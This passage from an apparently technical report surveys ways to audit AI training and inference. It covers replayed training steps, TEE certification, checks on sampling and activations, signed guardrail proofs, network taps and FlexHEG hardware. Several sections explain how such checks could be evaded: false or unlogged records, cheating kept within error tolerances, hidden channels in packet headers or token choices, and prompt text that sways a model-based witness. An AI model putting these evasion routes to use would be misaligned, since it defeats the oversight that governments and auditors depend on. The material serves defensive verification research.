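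Xia and colleagues' system, ReplayAudit, doesn't need a TEE, but the auditor must have access to the model and the data. At each step, the provider records the loss, the size of the change in the weights, the learning rate and a hash of the data. Every few steps, it also saves a full checkpoint. The weights alone aren't enough to resume training exactly, so the checkpoint must also include the states of the optimizer and the random number generator, and the positions in the learning-rate schedule and the dataset.

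The provider seals all of this with hashes before the auditor chooses what to check. The auditor then gives each step a score for how unusual it looks:

aᵢ = |dᵢ − m(d)| / b(d) + |uᵢ − m(u)| / b(u)

dᵢ is the change in loss since the previous step and uᵢ is the size of the change in the weights. m is the median over all steps, and b measures how widely the values normally vary. About 80% of the checks go to randomly chosen steps from the top-scoring 15%, and the rest to steps chosen at random from all those remaining. For each chosen step, the auditor loads the last checkpoint before it, repeats the training up to that step and requires an exact match. A high score only guides the choice and doesn't count as evidence of cheating.

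In one test, Xia and colleagues put two false reports and one skipped update into a 100-step fine-tuning run of a 7-billion-parameter model. The auditor drew ten steps and rejected the eighth one it checked, where the provider had reported no change in the weights but the rerun changed them. The audit took about 145 seconds, and the training took 363. The auditor had to rerun 34 steps to check eight, because most of the chosen steps did not come directly after a checkpoint.

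Whether the scores help depends on the kind of cheating. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Xia and colleagues worked out how many checks would give a 90% chance of selecting a false step:

| Deviation in a 100-step run | Checks guided by scores | Checks at random | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate four times too high in 5 steps | 12 | 37 | −49% |
| Learning rate four times too high in 10 steps | 6 | 20 | −67% |
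| Update skipped in 5 steps | 46 | 37 | +38% |

None of the skipped updates had a score in the top 15%, so most of the guided checks were wasted. A real auditor wouldn't know how many false steps there were or what kind, so they couldn't calculate these numbers in advance. The provider writes the records, so it could also report values that look normal. If the auditor knows little about the provider's likely methods, random selection is probably safer.

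Exact matches require the auditor to use the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider. With both matched, Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 training steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Training the 7-billion-parameter model took 13% to 50% longer, depending on the length of the text sequences. Nearly all of the extra time came from making the calculations deterministic, while recording and hashing added less than 1%. The total slowdown was much smaller than OPEN-1B's, though the workloads differ. Xia and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

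### Certifying private training on older GPUs

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check training while it runs, to show a regulator that a company used differential privacy. Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. The standard method calculates a gradient for each example, shrinks any gradient longer than a limit C, averages the gradients and adds random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company has a reason to leave it out.

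GPUs such as the V100 and A100 have no TEE, so Ge and colleagues use one on the host's processor. The TEE keeps the official copy of the weights and generates the noise, while the untrusted GPU calculates and averages the gradients. After the GPU has submitted its average for a step, the TEE secretly decides, with probability p, whether to recalculate it. If the GPU submits M false results, the chance of catching at least one is

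P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴹ

If the TEE checks each step with probability p = 0.1, it would have a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of 50 false steps. Training continues while the TEE runs its checks, and the TEE issues a certificate only after all of them have passed. To keep up with training, it needs to run roughly p × (time to check a step) / (time to train a step) checks in parallel.

The two chips round differently, so this system must tolerate small differences between their results. Ge and colleagues limit how much an owner can gain from this tolerance. The TEE adds up the small differences it finds and stops the run if the total exceeds a limit. If a difference is unusually large, the TEE repeats the calculation with 64-bit numbers and either rejects the result or counts it towards a second limit. For the language models they tested, the total deviation that could pass was equivalent to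 at most 9.5 completely false steps, with 95% confidence.

Checking 10% of the steps made private training of language models 4% to 15% slower, whereas training entirely inside the TEE took 8 to 9 times as long. The largest of these models, GPT-2 Medium and RoBERTa-large, have only about 355 million parameters. Ge and colleagues ran the tests on a recent GPU, the RTX PRO 6000, so the overhead could be different on older hardware.

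They chose 50 false steps as the threshold for detection because, in their experiments, fewer did little to improve the model and caused no measurable extra leakage of personal data. This assumes the company wants a more accurate model. In their worst-case analysis, a few false steps aimed at one person's data could weaken that person's formal privacy guarantee by a factor of hundreds. The certificate is therefore better evidence that a company didn't cheat to improve its model than that it didn't try to expose someone's data.

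### What each system requires

| System | What the verifier relies on | What the owner keeps | Slowdown of training | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verde | one honest provider | checkpoints at several levels of detail | 67–126% on A100s for Llama models, and at least two runs | 8 billion parameters |
| OPEN-1B | public data and reproducible software | all data, a hash for each step, a checkpoint every 100 steps | 5 to 7 times slower | 1.6 billion |
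| AFTUNE | a TEE on the provider's processor | hashed inputs and outputs of each block | 11–28% for the 14-billion-parameter model | 14 billion |
| ReplayAudit | access to model and data, and a matching GPU | a record of each step, a checkpoint every few steps | 13–50% for the 7-billion-parameter model | 7 billion for a full audit, 14 billion for exact reruns |
| Ge and colleagues | a TEE on the company's processor | mainly the steps still waiting for a check | 4–15% with 10% of steps checked | about 355 million |

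Each training entry in a daemon's log should therefore include hashes of the job's checkpoints, data and settings. The hashes take up little space and let an auditor choose later how to check the job. The owner would still need to store the underlying data, possibly for years.

All of these tests were much smaller than the largest training runs. OPEN-1B took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size in Shavit's inspection example, would be about 26,000 times larger. The auditor might need to check only a similar number of segments, but each one could occupy thousands of accelerators, and the auditor would need access to a cluster that could repeat it.

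### When the model generates its own training data

Reinforcement learning complicates all of these checks. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a program, another model or a person scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The answers depend on the model's current weights, so they don't exist before the run starts. Shavit lists the share of training done by reinforcement learning as a property a verifier might want to establish. However, every published test of the systems above used a fixed dataset. AFTUNE's chain of blocks, for example, starts partly from data that the client hashed in advance.

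A transcript of reinforcement learning would need to include the prompts, the answers, the scores, the random seeds and the version of the weights that generated each answer. The auditor could then retrain from the recorded answers and scores, as in any other job. But this would confirm only that the new weights follow from the recorded answers, because retraining would still reproduce those weights if the answers came from another model or a forbidden dataset.

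The auditor would therefore also have to check that the recorded weights could have produced the answers, which is a problem of verifying inference. Rounding is a greater obstacle here than in ordinary training. A tiny rounding difference can change one token, and every later token depends on it, so an honest rerun may produce a completely different answer. The memorisation test would probably be less useful, since a model tends to do well on text it has just written even if it hasn't trained on that text.

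Some scores are easier for an auditor to check than others. A program that tests code or compares a mathematical answer with the correct one should give the same score when rerun. A human rater might give a different score, and a website the model used during training may have changed. In these cases, the auditor would have to rely on a record made at the time, preferably signed by someone other than the owner.

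Generating the answers can also take a large share of a job's GPU time. If the auditor repeated only the weight updates, the owner could overstate the time spent generating answers and use the difference for unlogged work.

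## How could an auditor check logged inference?

An auditor needs to know whether the recorded weights produced the recorded answers, both in reinforcement learning and whenever a company sells an answer to a customer. The log entry for an answer is a claim that a specific model, given a specific input and settings, produced that answer at a specific time. The invented entry below contains what an auditor would need to test that claim.

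| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | hash of model M's weights, in a 16-bit number format |
| Input | hash of the full prompt, including the provider's own instructions |
| Settings | temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95, seed 90,417 |
| Output | hash of the 412 tokens returned |
| System | type and number of GPUs, software versions, batch size at each token |
| Time | 30 November 2026, 14:02:07 to 14:02:15 |

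A language model scores every possible next token, and the software picks a token at random, favouring those with high scores. The temperature sets how strongly it favours them, top-p excludes the least likely tokens, and the seed determines the random numbers. The provider keeps the prompt and answer, and shows them only if the auditor selects that log entry.

An auditor can test most of these fields by recomputing the answer, but not the time. To check the time, the auditor has to rely on when the entry's hash left the machine. If the verifier also supplied part of the seed that morning, a long answer that matches the seed was almost certainly generated after the verifier supplied it.

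### How inference differs from training

An auditor can easily repeat a whole inference job because an answer takes seconds to generate, whereas a training run can last for months. A small sample of answers is also informative, because a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model has to do so for many answers to save much money.

Inference is also harder to check because the prompts belong to users, who may not want an auditor to read them. Without the sampling seed, a rerun will usually produce different tokens even if the provider is honest. Providers also batch requests from several users, which affects the rounding. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and gave 80 different answers.

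An auditor who finds a mismatch can't assume that it was deliberate, because honest providers make mistakes too. Karvonen and colleagues also cite an evaluation of companies that serve the open model Kimi K2. Some companies' versions were only 61% to 72% similar to a reference version in how they called outside tools.

### Recomputing one answer

The auditor can feed the prompt and the recorded answer to the model together, which gives the scores for every position in a single pass, instead of generating a new answer. This typically processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation. It also prevents one rounding difference from invalidating the rest of the comparison, because the auditor always continues from the recorded tokens.

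Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, then repeats the random choice. Common inference software adds a random number gᵢ, multiplied by the temperature T, to the score ℓᵢ of each token and picks the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

The seed fixes the random numbers, so the auditor can calculate the same totals. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the temperature is 1:

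| Token | Model's score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 5.00 | 0.21 | 5.21 |
| Sydney | 3.50 | 1.72 | 5.22 |
| Melbourne | 2.00 | 0.40 | 2.40 |

The auditor's calculation gives Sydney. If the log records Canberra, the totals for the two cities differ by only 0.01, which rounding could explain. If it records Melbourne, the difference is 2.82, which would be much harder to explain. The auditor averages these differences over many tokens and compares the average with the normal range for honest runs on trusted hardware.

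In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With about 300 tokens and a 1% false-alarm rate, the method almost perfectly distinguished the declared model from a version compressed to 4 bits per weight. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, storing the model's working memory of earlier tokens (the KV cache) in an 8-bit format. At a few dollars per million tokens, checking 10,000 tokens would cost a few cents.

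The method was less sensitive when the auditor had to accept results from several types of GPU as valid. In that case, the auditor couldn't use the average difference to reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 for Qwen3-30B. When provider and auditor both used H200s, a few thousand tokens were enough to tell them apart. An auditor who knows the provider's hardware and software can therefore set a much tighter tolerance.

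Token-DiFR also requires the model's weights and the provider's sampling procedure. Karvonen and colleagues did not test it with speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check. Anyone can already use Token-DiFR on open models by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the need for a seed, but the result applies to other requests only if the provider handles them the same way.

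### Recording the model's internal state

A compressed model often picks the same token as the full model, so a token is weak evidence of how it was computed. The provider can instead record some of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token. Recording all of them would take too much space. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) calculate in *TOPLOC* that the last layer's activations alone would fill 6.7 terabytes for 100,000 exchanges with a 70-billion-parameter model.

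Once every 32 tokens, TOPLOC records only the 128 largest activations in the last layer, because rounding affects large values less. It encodes each set as a polynomial that takes 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token. The auditor recomputes the activations and counts how many differ in their exponent, the part of a number that gives its rough size. The auditor rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 differ, or if the remaining digits are too far apart.

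In tests of TOPLOC, honest runs had at most 28 mismatches, even across different GPUs and software. Changing the prompt caused at least 67, and using another model caused at least 125. TOPLOC therefore gave no false alarms and detected all of these changes. However, Ong and colleagues chose the limits after looking at the errors in these experiments, so the error rates could be higher elsewhere. They also warn that the margin between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic is small. For a 13-billion-parameter model, recording added 0.26 milliseconds per token, and a check took 81 milliseconds.

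Karvonen and colleagues' second method, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations by multiplying them by a random matrix. It detected 4-bit compression from two tokens. To detect the 8-bit KV cache with near-perfect accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B on matching hardware, it needed 0.31 bytes per token, compared with 0.63 for TOPLOC. When the provider ran Qwen3-30B on an A100 and the auditor used an H200, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32. At 8 bytes per token, a provider generating a trillion tokens a day would have to log 8 terabytes daily.

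An auditor can use activations to check that the declared model processed the text, but not that it chose the tokens. A log entry could therefore describe most of the computation accurately and still misstate the source of the answer. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods where the stakes are high.

### Exact matches and the limits of tolerance

Checks that allow a numerical tolerance can miss serious errors. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) tested a set of such checks on faulty versions of 8-bit calculations. Four of the five kinds of fault in the last stage of the calculation, covering 4,704 of 8,232 test cases, passed every check, even when they corrupted every number in the output. The checks were much better at detecting wrong inputs to the calculation.

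Exact recomputation avoids this problem. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that ordinary inference software gave identical bits whenever the GPU type, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work among GPUs were the same. A few GPU kernels for compressed models were exceptions, because their threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. The provider mainly has to add the batch size of each forward pass to its records. The auditor may not need the same GPU, because a program running on a CPU reproduced the results of four Nvidia GPU models bit for bit. The largest such test was a full forward pass of a 4-billion-parameter model.

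This would let an auditor pass or fail each logged answer instead of making a statistical judgement about many. It would also leave the provider less room to alter the computation or hide a message in the choice of tokens. But an honest provider would have to record its configuration correctly, because an unreported software update could cause every later entry to fail.

### Checking a model the auditor can't have

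All of these methods assume that the auditor can run the model, which companies with secret weights are unlikely to allow. AFTUNE, which checks blocks of a training job in a TEE on the provider's machine, can also check inference there by recomputing a few of the model's layers for a single answer. However, Jin and colleagues found that rounding differences in the usual 16-bit format were too large for this check to be meaningful. The differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller with 32-bit numbers, but most services don't run in that format.

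*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an auditor pose as an ordinary customer. The provider publishes a commitment to its full-precision model and commits to the token scores behind each answer. After receiving some answers, the auditor reveals which requests were its own. The provider must then prove how far its scores were from those of the full-precision model on the same tokens, without revealing the weights. The audit would also detect extra tokens reported to inflate a bill, even if the provider hides the model's reasoning from the customer.

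The check can work even if it misses most false answers. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the check detects only 1% of the false answers, with no false alarms, about 3,000 requests give a 95% chance of catching the provider. Guo and colleagues report a throughput loss of about 1%. They assume that the provider cheats to save money and can't tell the auditor from other customers. If the provider cheated on only one request in a thousand, the auditor would need about 300,000 requests. An owner hiding a forbidden use might need even fewer than one false entry in a thousand.

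Proving every answer cryptographically would remove the need for sampling, but one system that Karvonen and colleagues cite would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. Newer schemes therefore prove or check only parts of each answer. *TensorCommitments* (2026) says such a check does not cover the layers and values it doesn't sample, differences within the tolerance, or errors in the recorded inputs unless it samples those too. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which applies sampled proofs to models of up to 70 billion parameters, likewise warns that a committed record can contain false computation outside the part the auditor checks.

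| Method | What the provider records | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | the seed, with the prompt and answer | detects 4-bit compression in about 300 tokens | small changes when hardware varies |
| TOPLOC | about 8 bytes per token | caught every swapped model and altered prompt tested | who chose the tokens |
| Activation-DiFR | from under 1 to about 30 bytes per token | detects 4-bit compression in 2 tokens | who chose the tokens |
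| Exact recomputation | configuration, and batch size for each pass | pass or fail for each answer | answers from GPU kernels that don't give repeatable results |
| IMMACULATE | commitments to token scores | 95% detection with 3,000 requests in its example | rare cheating |

### Signing the result as it happens

A TEE can instead run the model and sign the result, so nobody has to repeat the work. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for safety benchmarks. The auditor and the model's owner each load their encrypted files into a TEE, which runs the test and signs a statement linking hashes of the model, the test code and the test data to the score. Neither side sees the other's files. In this design, a TEE could later give a user a signed statement that the model with this score produced a particular answer.

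The prototype used a 4-bit compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B in AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's isolated virtual machines. Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, including MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Four processor cores without an enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
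| L40S GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave was 10% slower than the same number of ordinary cores, but it needed a larger machine and so cost 2.2 times as much. It cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. (The paper gives 21.7, but by its own figures that is the ratio between the ordinary CPU and the GPU.) Most of the difference comes from running the model on a CPU, so the prototype's cost is a poor guide to the cost of signing results on a GPU with its own TEE, which Asad and Grunseid's measurements suggest could be much lower.

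*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets users check that an AI agent's response passed through the guardrail its developer declared. An AI agent is a program that uses a model to plan and carry out tasks, and a guardrail is a filter that checks for unsafe or false content. A public program containing the guardrail runs in an enclave and controls the developer's private agent. For each response, the enclave signs a hash of the public program together with a hash of the request and response. Signing took about 0.1 seconds, and running inside the enclave made the other steps 25% to 38% slower.

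In a workload log, the signature is evidence about the program that called the model. It does not show that the response is safe. In Jin, Duan and colleagues' tests, one guardrail missed 46% of unsafe content, and a developer could also design an agent to get past it. The signature also does not identify the model that wrote the response. The prototype called GPT-5.1 through OpenAI's ordinary online service, so the enclave could attest to the request it sent and the reply it received, but not to what happened on the accelerator. A log entry about the accelerator itself would need a TEE that included the GPU.

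*Beyond Training* rates this kind of signed inference as achievable in the near term. It estimates that providers could meet a legal requirement for it within two to three years by adapting the TEEs that cloud companies already offer.

### Answers that never entered the log

Even if an auditor checked 3,000 logged answers and all of them matched, the provider could have generated a billion more without logging them. An auditor posing as a customer could check only whether the provider logged the auditor's own requests, not whether it logged those it sends to its own models.

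Exact recomputation could give an auditor some help in detecting unlogged requests. If recomputing a logged request confirms that the GPU processed it in a batch of eight, the log should contain seven other requests from the same moment. But in the experiments in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, the content of the other requests never affected the result, so a match reveals only how many there were. Even that number is uncertain, because neighbouring batch sizes sometimes gave identical results. For prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, batch size did not affect how the model processed the prompt. If a GPU ran only unlogged requests, the auditor would have nothing to recompute.

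An auditor can also check inference entries against the training log. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring every model used for large-scale inference to have a declared training history. The hash of the weights in an inference entry should then match the hash of the final checkpoint of a logged training job. If it doesn't, the owner may have trained the model in a job it never logged. This check only works if the owner logs some use of the model.

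### Was it really inference?

An owner might also log a training job as inference. Unlike inference, training includes a backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, and an update that changes the weights. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* found the update particularly easy to recognize because it causes a brief, deep dip in the GPU's power draw. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests watching for changes to the weights in memory, which it expects to be feasible within three years. The same paper considers the number format a poor way to tell training from inference, since developers also train large models in low-precision formats.

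If the suspect is a cloud customer, the provider can do the checking. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) concludes that providers already have enough data to tell large-scale training from inference. The classifier in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* supports this, but it mislabeled about 3% of other work as training. At that rate, a provider with 1,000 GPUs doing only inference might get about 30 false alarms per round of checks. An auditor who suspects the provider needs a measurement that the provider can't alter, such as the current probe in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*.

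During inference, an accelerator draws current differently when reading a prompt than when generating an answer. When that probe's detector had learned only the pattern for generating answers, it flagged every recording of prompt reading as undeclared work.

An auditor would find it harder to tell whether a model is serving customers or writing training data for another model. Both consist of forward passes, so neither the power dip nor a change in the weights would distinguish them. A company generating data might keep its GPUs busier because nobody is waiting for the answers, but a customer's large overnight batch of documents would have the same effect. Reinforcement learning is easier to recognize because the weights change between rounds of answers and each new version has a different hash.

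To identify the purpose, the auditor would have to know who sent the prompts, what they asked for and where the answers went. A language model could read the prompts on the auditor's behalf. In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) runs such a model in a TEE, where it inspects private files and answers only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so forty questions can reveal at most 80 bits of information. The TEE signs a hash chain of the exchange, so the owner can't later deny what it showed. Rowstron tested this on the source code of 21 computer science papers, and it would still need testing on inference logs. Text in the files can also sway the model's verdict. The signed record preserves evidence of this but doesn't prevent it.

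An auditor could also compare the training log with the inference log. If a training job used model-written text, each piece should match an output in the inference log. Text with no match would suggest unlogged inference or an outside source. This check would not cover data that the owner used only in unlogged training.

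## Can devices outside the host make the record instead?

An audit of logged training or inference checks entries written by software on the host, so it misses any work the host never logged. A network tap, a recording device outside the host, could instead copy or hash the data passing over a cable without relying on the machines at either end. It needs far less logic than a host or an accelerator, so outsiders can inspect it separately, and technicians can add it to existing data centres.

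*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a verification system built around such taps. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, published it as a working draft so that experts could point out its mistakes. Cankaya designed the system for the hardest case, an agreement between rival states with the best hackers in the world. The equipment should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

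### Following one request

Suppose a group of servers connects to the outside world only through the verifier's tap. A customer's prompt passes the tap on its way in and the answer passes it on the way out, both mixed with other customers' traffic, file transfers and administrators' commands.

The tap hashes the contents of the traffic in groups of packets and sends the hashes over an optical fibre to both the prover and the verifier, who each store every hash with its arrival time. The tap adds no timestamps of its own, because their last digits could carry hidden information. The prover also has a copy of the traffic, so it recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. It then keeps the traffic, or whatever it needs to regenerate it. The verifier receives only hashes, and the customer's data stay in the building.

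Perhaps months later, the verifier picks a random sample of hashes and sends the list to an auditing room inside the prover's data centre. The room has no other connection to the outside. It contains at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The prover supplies the traffic behind each chosen hash, along with the model, settings and software versions needed to repeat the work. Each set of computers checks the traffic against the hash, reassembles the prompt and answer, and runs the model again. It can also check the model against a list of permitted ones. The sets then compare results, and a result leaves the room only if they agree. If nothing is wrong, that result may be only the hashes they checked.

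A computer simple enough to secure against a hostile state would be too slow to run a large model. Each party's secure computer therefore passes the inputs to an ordinary accelerator but withholds the prover's claimed answer, so even a compromised accelerator can't copy it.

Tapping the link is a large improvement on a daemon. If a job's traffic crosses the link, the tap leaves a hash of it whether or not the host logged the job, and the prover may have to explain that hash. But the tap does not record computation, so a job that used data already in the building and sent nothing out would leave no hash.

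### What the prover's manifest adds

The tap reads the headers that address each packet and ignores the contents. Cankaya would build it from fixed circuits with no software, so there would be little for an attacker to exploit or an inspector to check. A tap that interpreted prompts and files would need much more complicated logic and frequent updates. The verifier instead interprets them in the auditing room, where it can run new software on old records. A prover that wanted to disguise a job would therefore have to anticipate analysis methods developed later.

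The drawback is that hashes don't line up with prompts or answers. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. Suppose the prover sends out an answer of 120 tokens, then one of 70, then a file. The prover keeps a manifest that matches the hashes to these items:

| Hash | Packets | What the manifest lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–150 | all 120 tokens of answer 1; tokens 1–30 of answer 2 |
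| 2 | 151–300 | tokens 31–70 of answer 2; start of the file |

Without the manifest, the verifier couldn't tell answers from file downloads and would have to challenge long runs of hashes to be sure of getting complete items. The prover can give the verifier a public version of the manifest with only labels such as "prompt completion" and keep a private version with the details needed for re-execution.

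The manifest is in effect the host's log, and a mediating daemon could write much of it. The verifier doesn't have to trust the manifest, because the auditing room checks sampled entries against hashes that the host did not make. An entry the daemon left out would show up as unexplained traffic.

The parties also have to agree on how much traffic each hash covers. If every token had its own packet and hash, a data centre with 100,000 GPUs could produce 200 petabytes of hashes a year. The verifier could also work out the answers by hashing each of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary and looking for matches. Hashing 100 packets at a time would prevent this and reduce the hashes to 2 petabytes a year. The prover would also need to store up to 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost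 of such a data centre.

### How rivals can use a device that only one of them trusts

The tap belongs to the verifier but handles the prover's secrets. Arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and according to Cankaya they have failed at anything beyond extremely simple chips. In Cankaya's design, each side relies only on its own chips and a few shared optical parts that contain no logic.

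One of these parts is the optical splitter. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together so that light sent into one continues through both. Inspectors can examine it under a microscope. A splitter on the tap's output gives the prover an exact copy of the data sent to the verifier.

The prover might still worry that the tap hides information in the timing of the hashes or in properties of the light that its receiver ignores. The prover's own equipment therefore receives the hashes, converts them to electrical signals and retransmits them as new light on its own schedule. Since the verifier doesn't trust that equipment, another splitter returns a copy of the forwarded hashes to the tap, which compares them with the originals.

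The link that carries challenges into the auditing room must not carry anything out. It has a laser only at the verifier's end and a receiver only at the other end. An optical isolator between them blocks light from travelling backwards, and the prover can monitor the link for any that gets through.

The customers' traffic needs a different safeguard. Packet headers contain some numbers that computers choose freely, so the prover could use them to send out information that the hashes of the contents don't cover. In the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose, a component called an active warden overwrites these numbers with random ones. Neither side can be allowed to choose the replacements. The prover commits to a random number r_P and the verifier to r_V, and after both have revealed their numbers the warden uses

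r = r_P ⊕ r_V

The symbol ⊕ means that each binary digit of r is 1 where the two numbers differ and 0 where they match. If either party chose its number at random, r is random too. Both parties can watch the warden's output through splitters to check that it used r. The warden also releases packets on a fixed schedule, which delays them by tens of milliseconds, about as long as a model takes to generate one or two tokens.

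### Telling faults from cheating

A prover fails the challenge if it can't produce traffic that matches the challenged hash. A mismatch in re-execution is harder to interpret, because the prover may have lied about the job or recorded the wrong software version, or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the auditing computers disagree, no result leaves the room and the parties investigate. The verifier could cause disagreements on purpose, and each disagreement could reveal one bit of the prover's secrets, so the parties would agree in advance on how many disagreements to tolerate.

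Cankaya recognizes that ambiguous failures weaken the system. An agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a violation, but a prover that could always blame a malfunction could break the agreement with little risk. Cankaya proposes that the parties test the system to learn which false alarms are typical and agree on steps for investigating any others, though the draft doesn't specify those steps.

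In the public comments on Cankaya's *System Overview*, one reader called this the least specified part of the proposal. The reader argued that a prover could keep its cheating within the normal range of errors, and that repeated false alarms would teach the verifier to ignore anomalies. The risk of even a single detection deters Aumann and Lindell's covert adversary, but only if a detection shows that somebody cheated.

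The size of this problem depends on the rate of honest errors. Suppose the verifier checks 3,000 records a day and one honest record in 1,000 fails. The verifier would then expect about 90 failures a month, give or take nine or ten. If the prover also falsified 0.1% of its records, the verifier would notice that failures had doubled. If it falsified 0.01%, there would be about 99 failures, and the verifier couldn't tell that month from an ordinary one. If honest records never failed, the nine failures caused by falsification would be conclusive evidence of it.

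The objection is therefore strongest for rules about how people use a model. Cankaya proposes having AI models read the sampled prompts and answers to look for forbidden uses, but these models would probably raise many false alarms. Whether a model's hash is on a list of permitted models is much less open to dispute.

### Tapping the outer link, the servers or the chips

*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) compares places to install taps. Most of its estimates are for a unit of 32 servers with 256 Nvidia H100 or H200 GPUs in total, which costs about $12 million including its share of the building. For scale, a 1 TB drive fills in about 10 seconds at 100 GB/s and in 1 second at 1 TB/s.

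| Tap point | Estimated data rate | Time to fill 1 TB | What a tap there could record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer link of one unit | 0.1 GB/s | 3 hours | prompts, answers, commands, files |
| Storage network of one unit | 375 GB/s (planned tap capacity) | 3 seconds | datasets read, weights loaded, checkpoints saved |
| Fibres from one unit to others | 25.6 TB/s | 0.04 seconds | gradients and other intermediate results |
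| Copper links between chips in a 72-GPU rack | 130 TB/s | 0.008 seconds | the exchanges between chips that share a model |

The outer link is the easiest to tap and carries the easiest traffic to understand. A large data centre with 200,000 GPUs would send out about 75 GB/s in total if the GPUs only answered prompts. Cankaya allowed for a hundred times as much traffic and estimated that the parts would cost $885,000, about 0.01% of the cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. This estimate excludes guards and inspections, which could easily cost more than the taps.

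Tapping the storage network would cost roughly 0.3% to 0.5% of a unit's price. The tap would hash everything, and the prover would keep the data until the verifier finished its checks. This would help show which models and datasets a job used, including any that were on site before the taps were installed.

Traffic between units is too heavy to record in full. Cankaya suggests putting a splitter on every fibre and connecting one randomly chosen fibre at a time to the recorder. Recording 0.01% of the traffic this way would cost about 0.2% of a unit's price. A gradient from a training run is practically unique, so even one captured piece can be compared with the declared run. But the piece contains only numbers, so the prover would have to label it with the job, layer and training step before anyone could check it.

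Engineers can't split a copper cable as they can a fibre. To tap one, they would need either modified switches from the chipmaker or extra electronics in each link, and Cankaya expects at least a year of work before manufacturing could begin. Chipmakers are also moving more traffic onto copper. Cankaya thinks a single rack of Nvidia's planned 576-GPU system could train what counted as a frontier model in early 2026. On Google's TPUs, more than 9,000 chips can work together before any traffic leaves their pod. For training runs that stay inside a rack or pod, a verifier would have to rely on taps at the storage network and the outer link.

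### FlexHEG: a guard on each accelerator

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would bring the recorder much closer to the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes two main components, a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The processor, which outsiders can audit, monitors the accelerator's use and checks it against agreed rules. The enclosure protects the hardware from physical tampering. The options range from changes to existing firmware to custom hardware. In the interlock version, the guarantee processor sits on the accelerator's data path, with direct access to the data going in and out.

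An interlock and a mediating daemon both stand between the requester and the accelerator, where they can check, record and refuse requests. Both also have difficulty working out the purpose of a computation from low-level operations. They differ mainly in how they can be bypassed. An administrator can bypass a daemon by changing the host's settings, while bypassing an interlock requires opening the enclosure or finding a flaw in the processor.

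| | Mediating daemon | FlexHEG interlock | Tap at the outer link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | on the host | in an enclosure with the accelerator | on the cable leaving the building |
| Can it refuse work? | yes | yes | no |
| What prevents a bypass | host settings | the enclosure | guards and inspected cabling |
| Who must trust its logic | everyone who uses the log | both prover and verifier | the verifier |
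| Use with existing accelerators | yes | needs new or modified hardware | yes |

An interlock could record work that never leaves the building, which a tap at the outer link can't. But both parties would have to trust a programmable processor that handles the prover's secrets, and every accelerator would need one. For rival states, Cankaya's taps avoid the need to trust such a processor, but they require an auditing room and a guarded building.

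### A guarded building with no other way out

The taps' record is complete only if all traffic passes through them. Cankaya therefore proposes that the parties continuously monitor the building's perimeter, the people who enter, the equipment they touch and the taps' cables. Sensors would detect unusual radio signals and sound, and inspectors would examine randomly chosen optical parts. If the building had an unknown link, the existing hashes would still be correct, but they would not cover that link's traffic.

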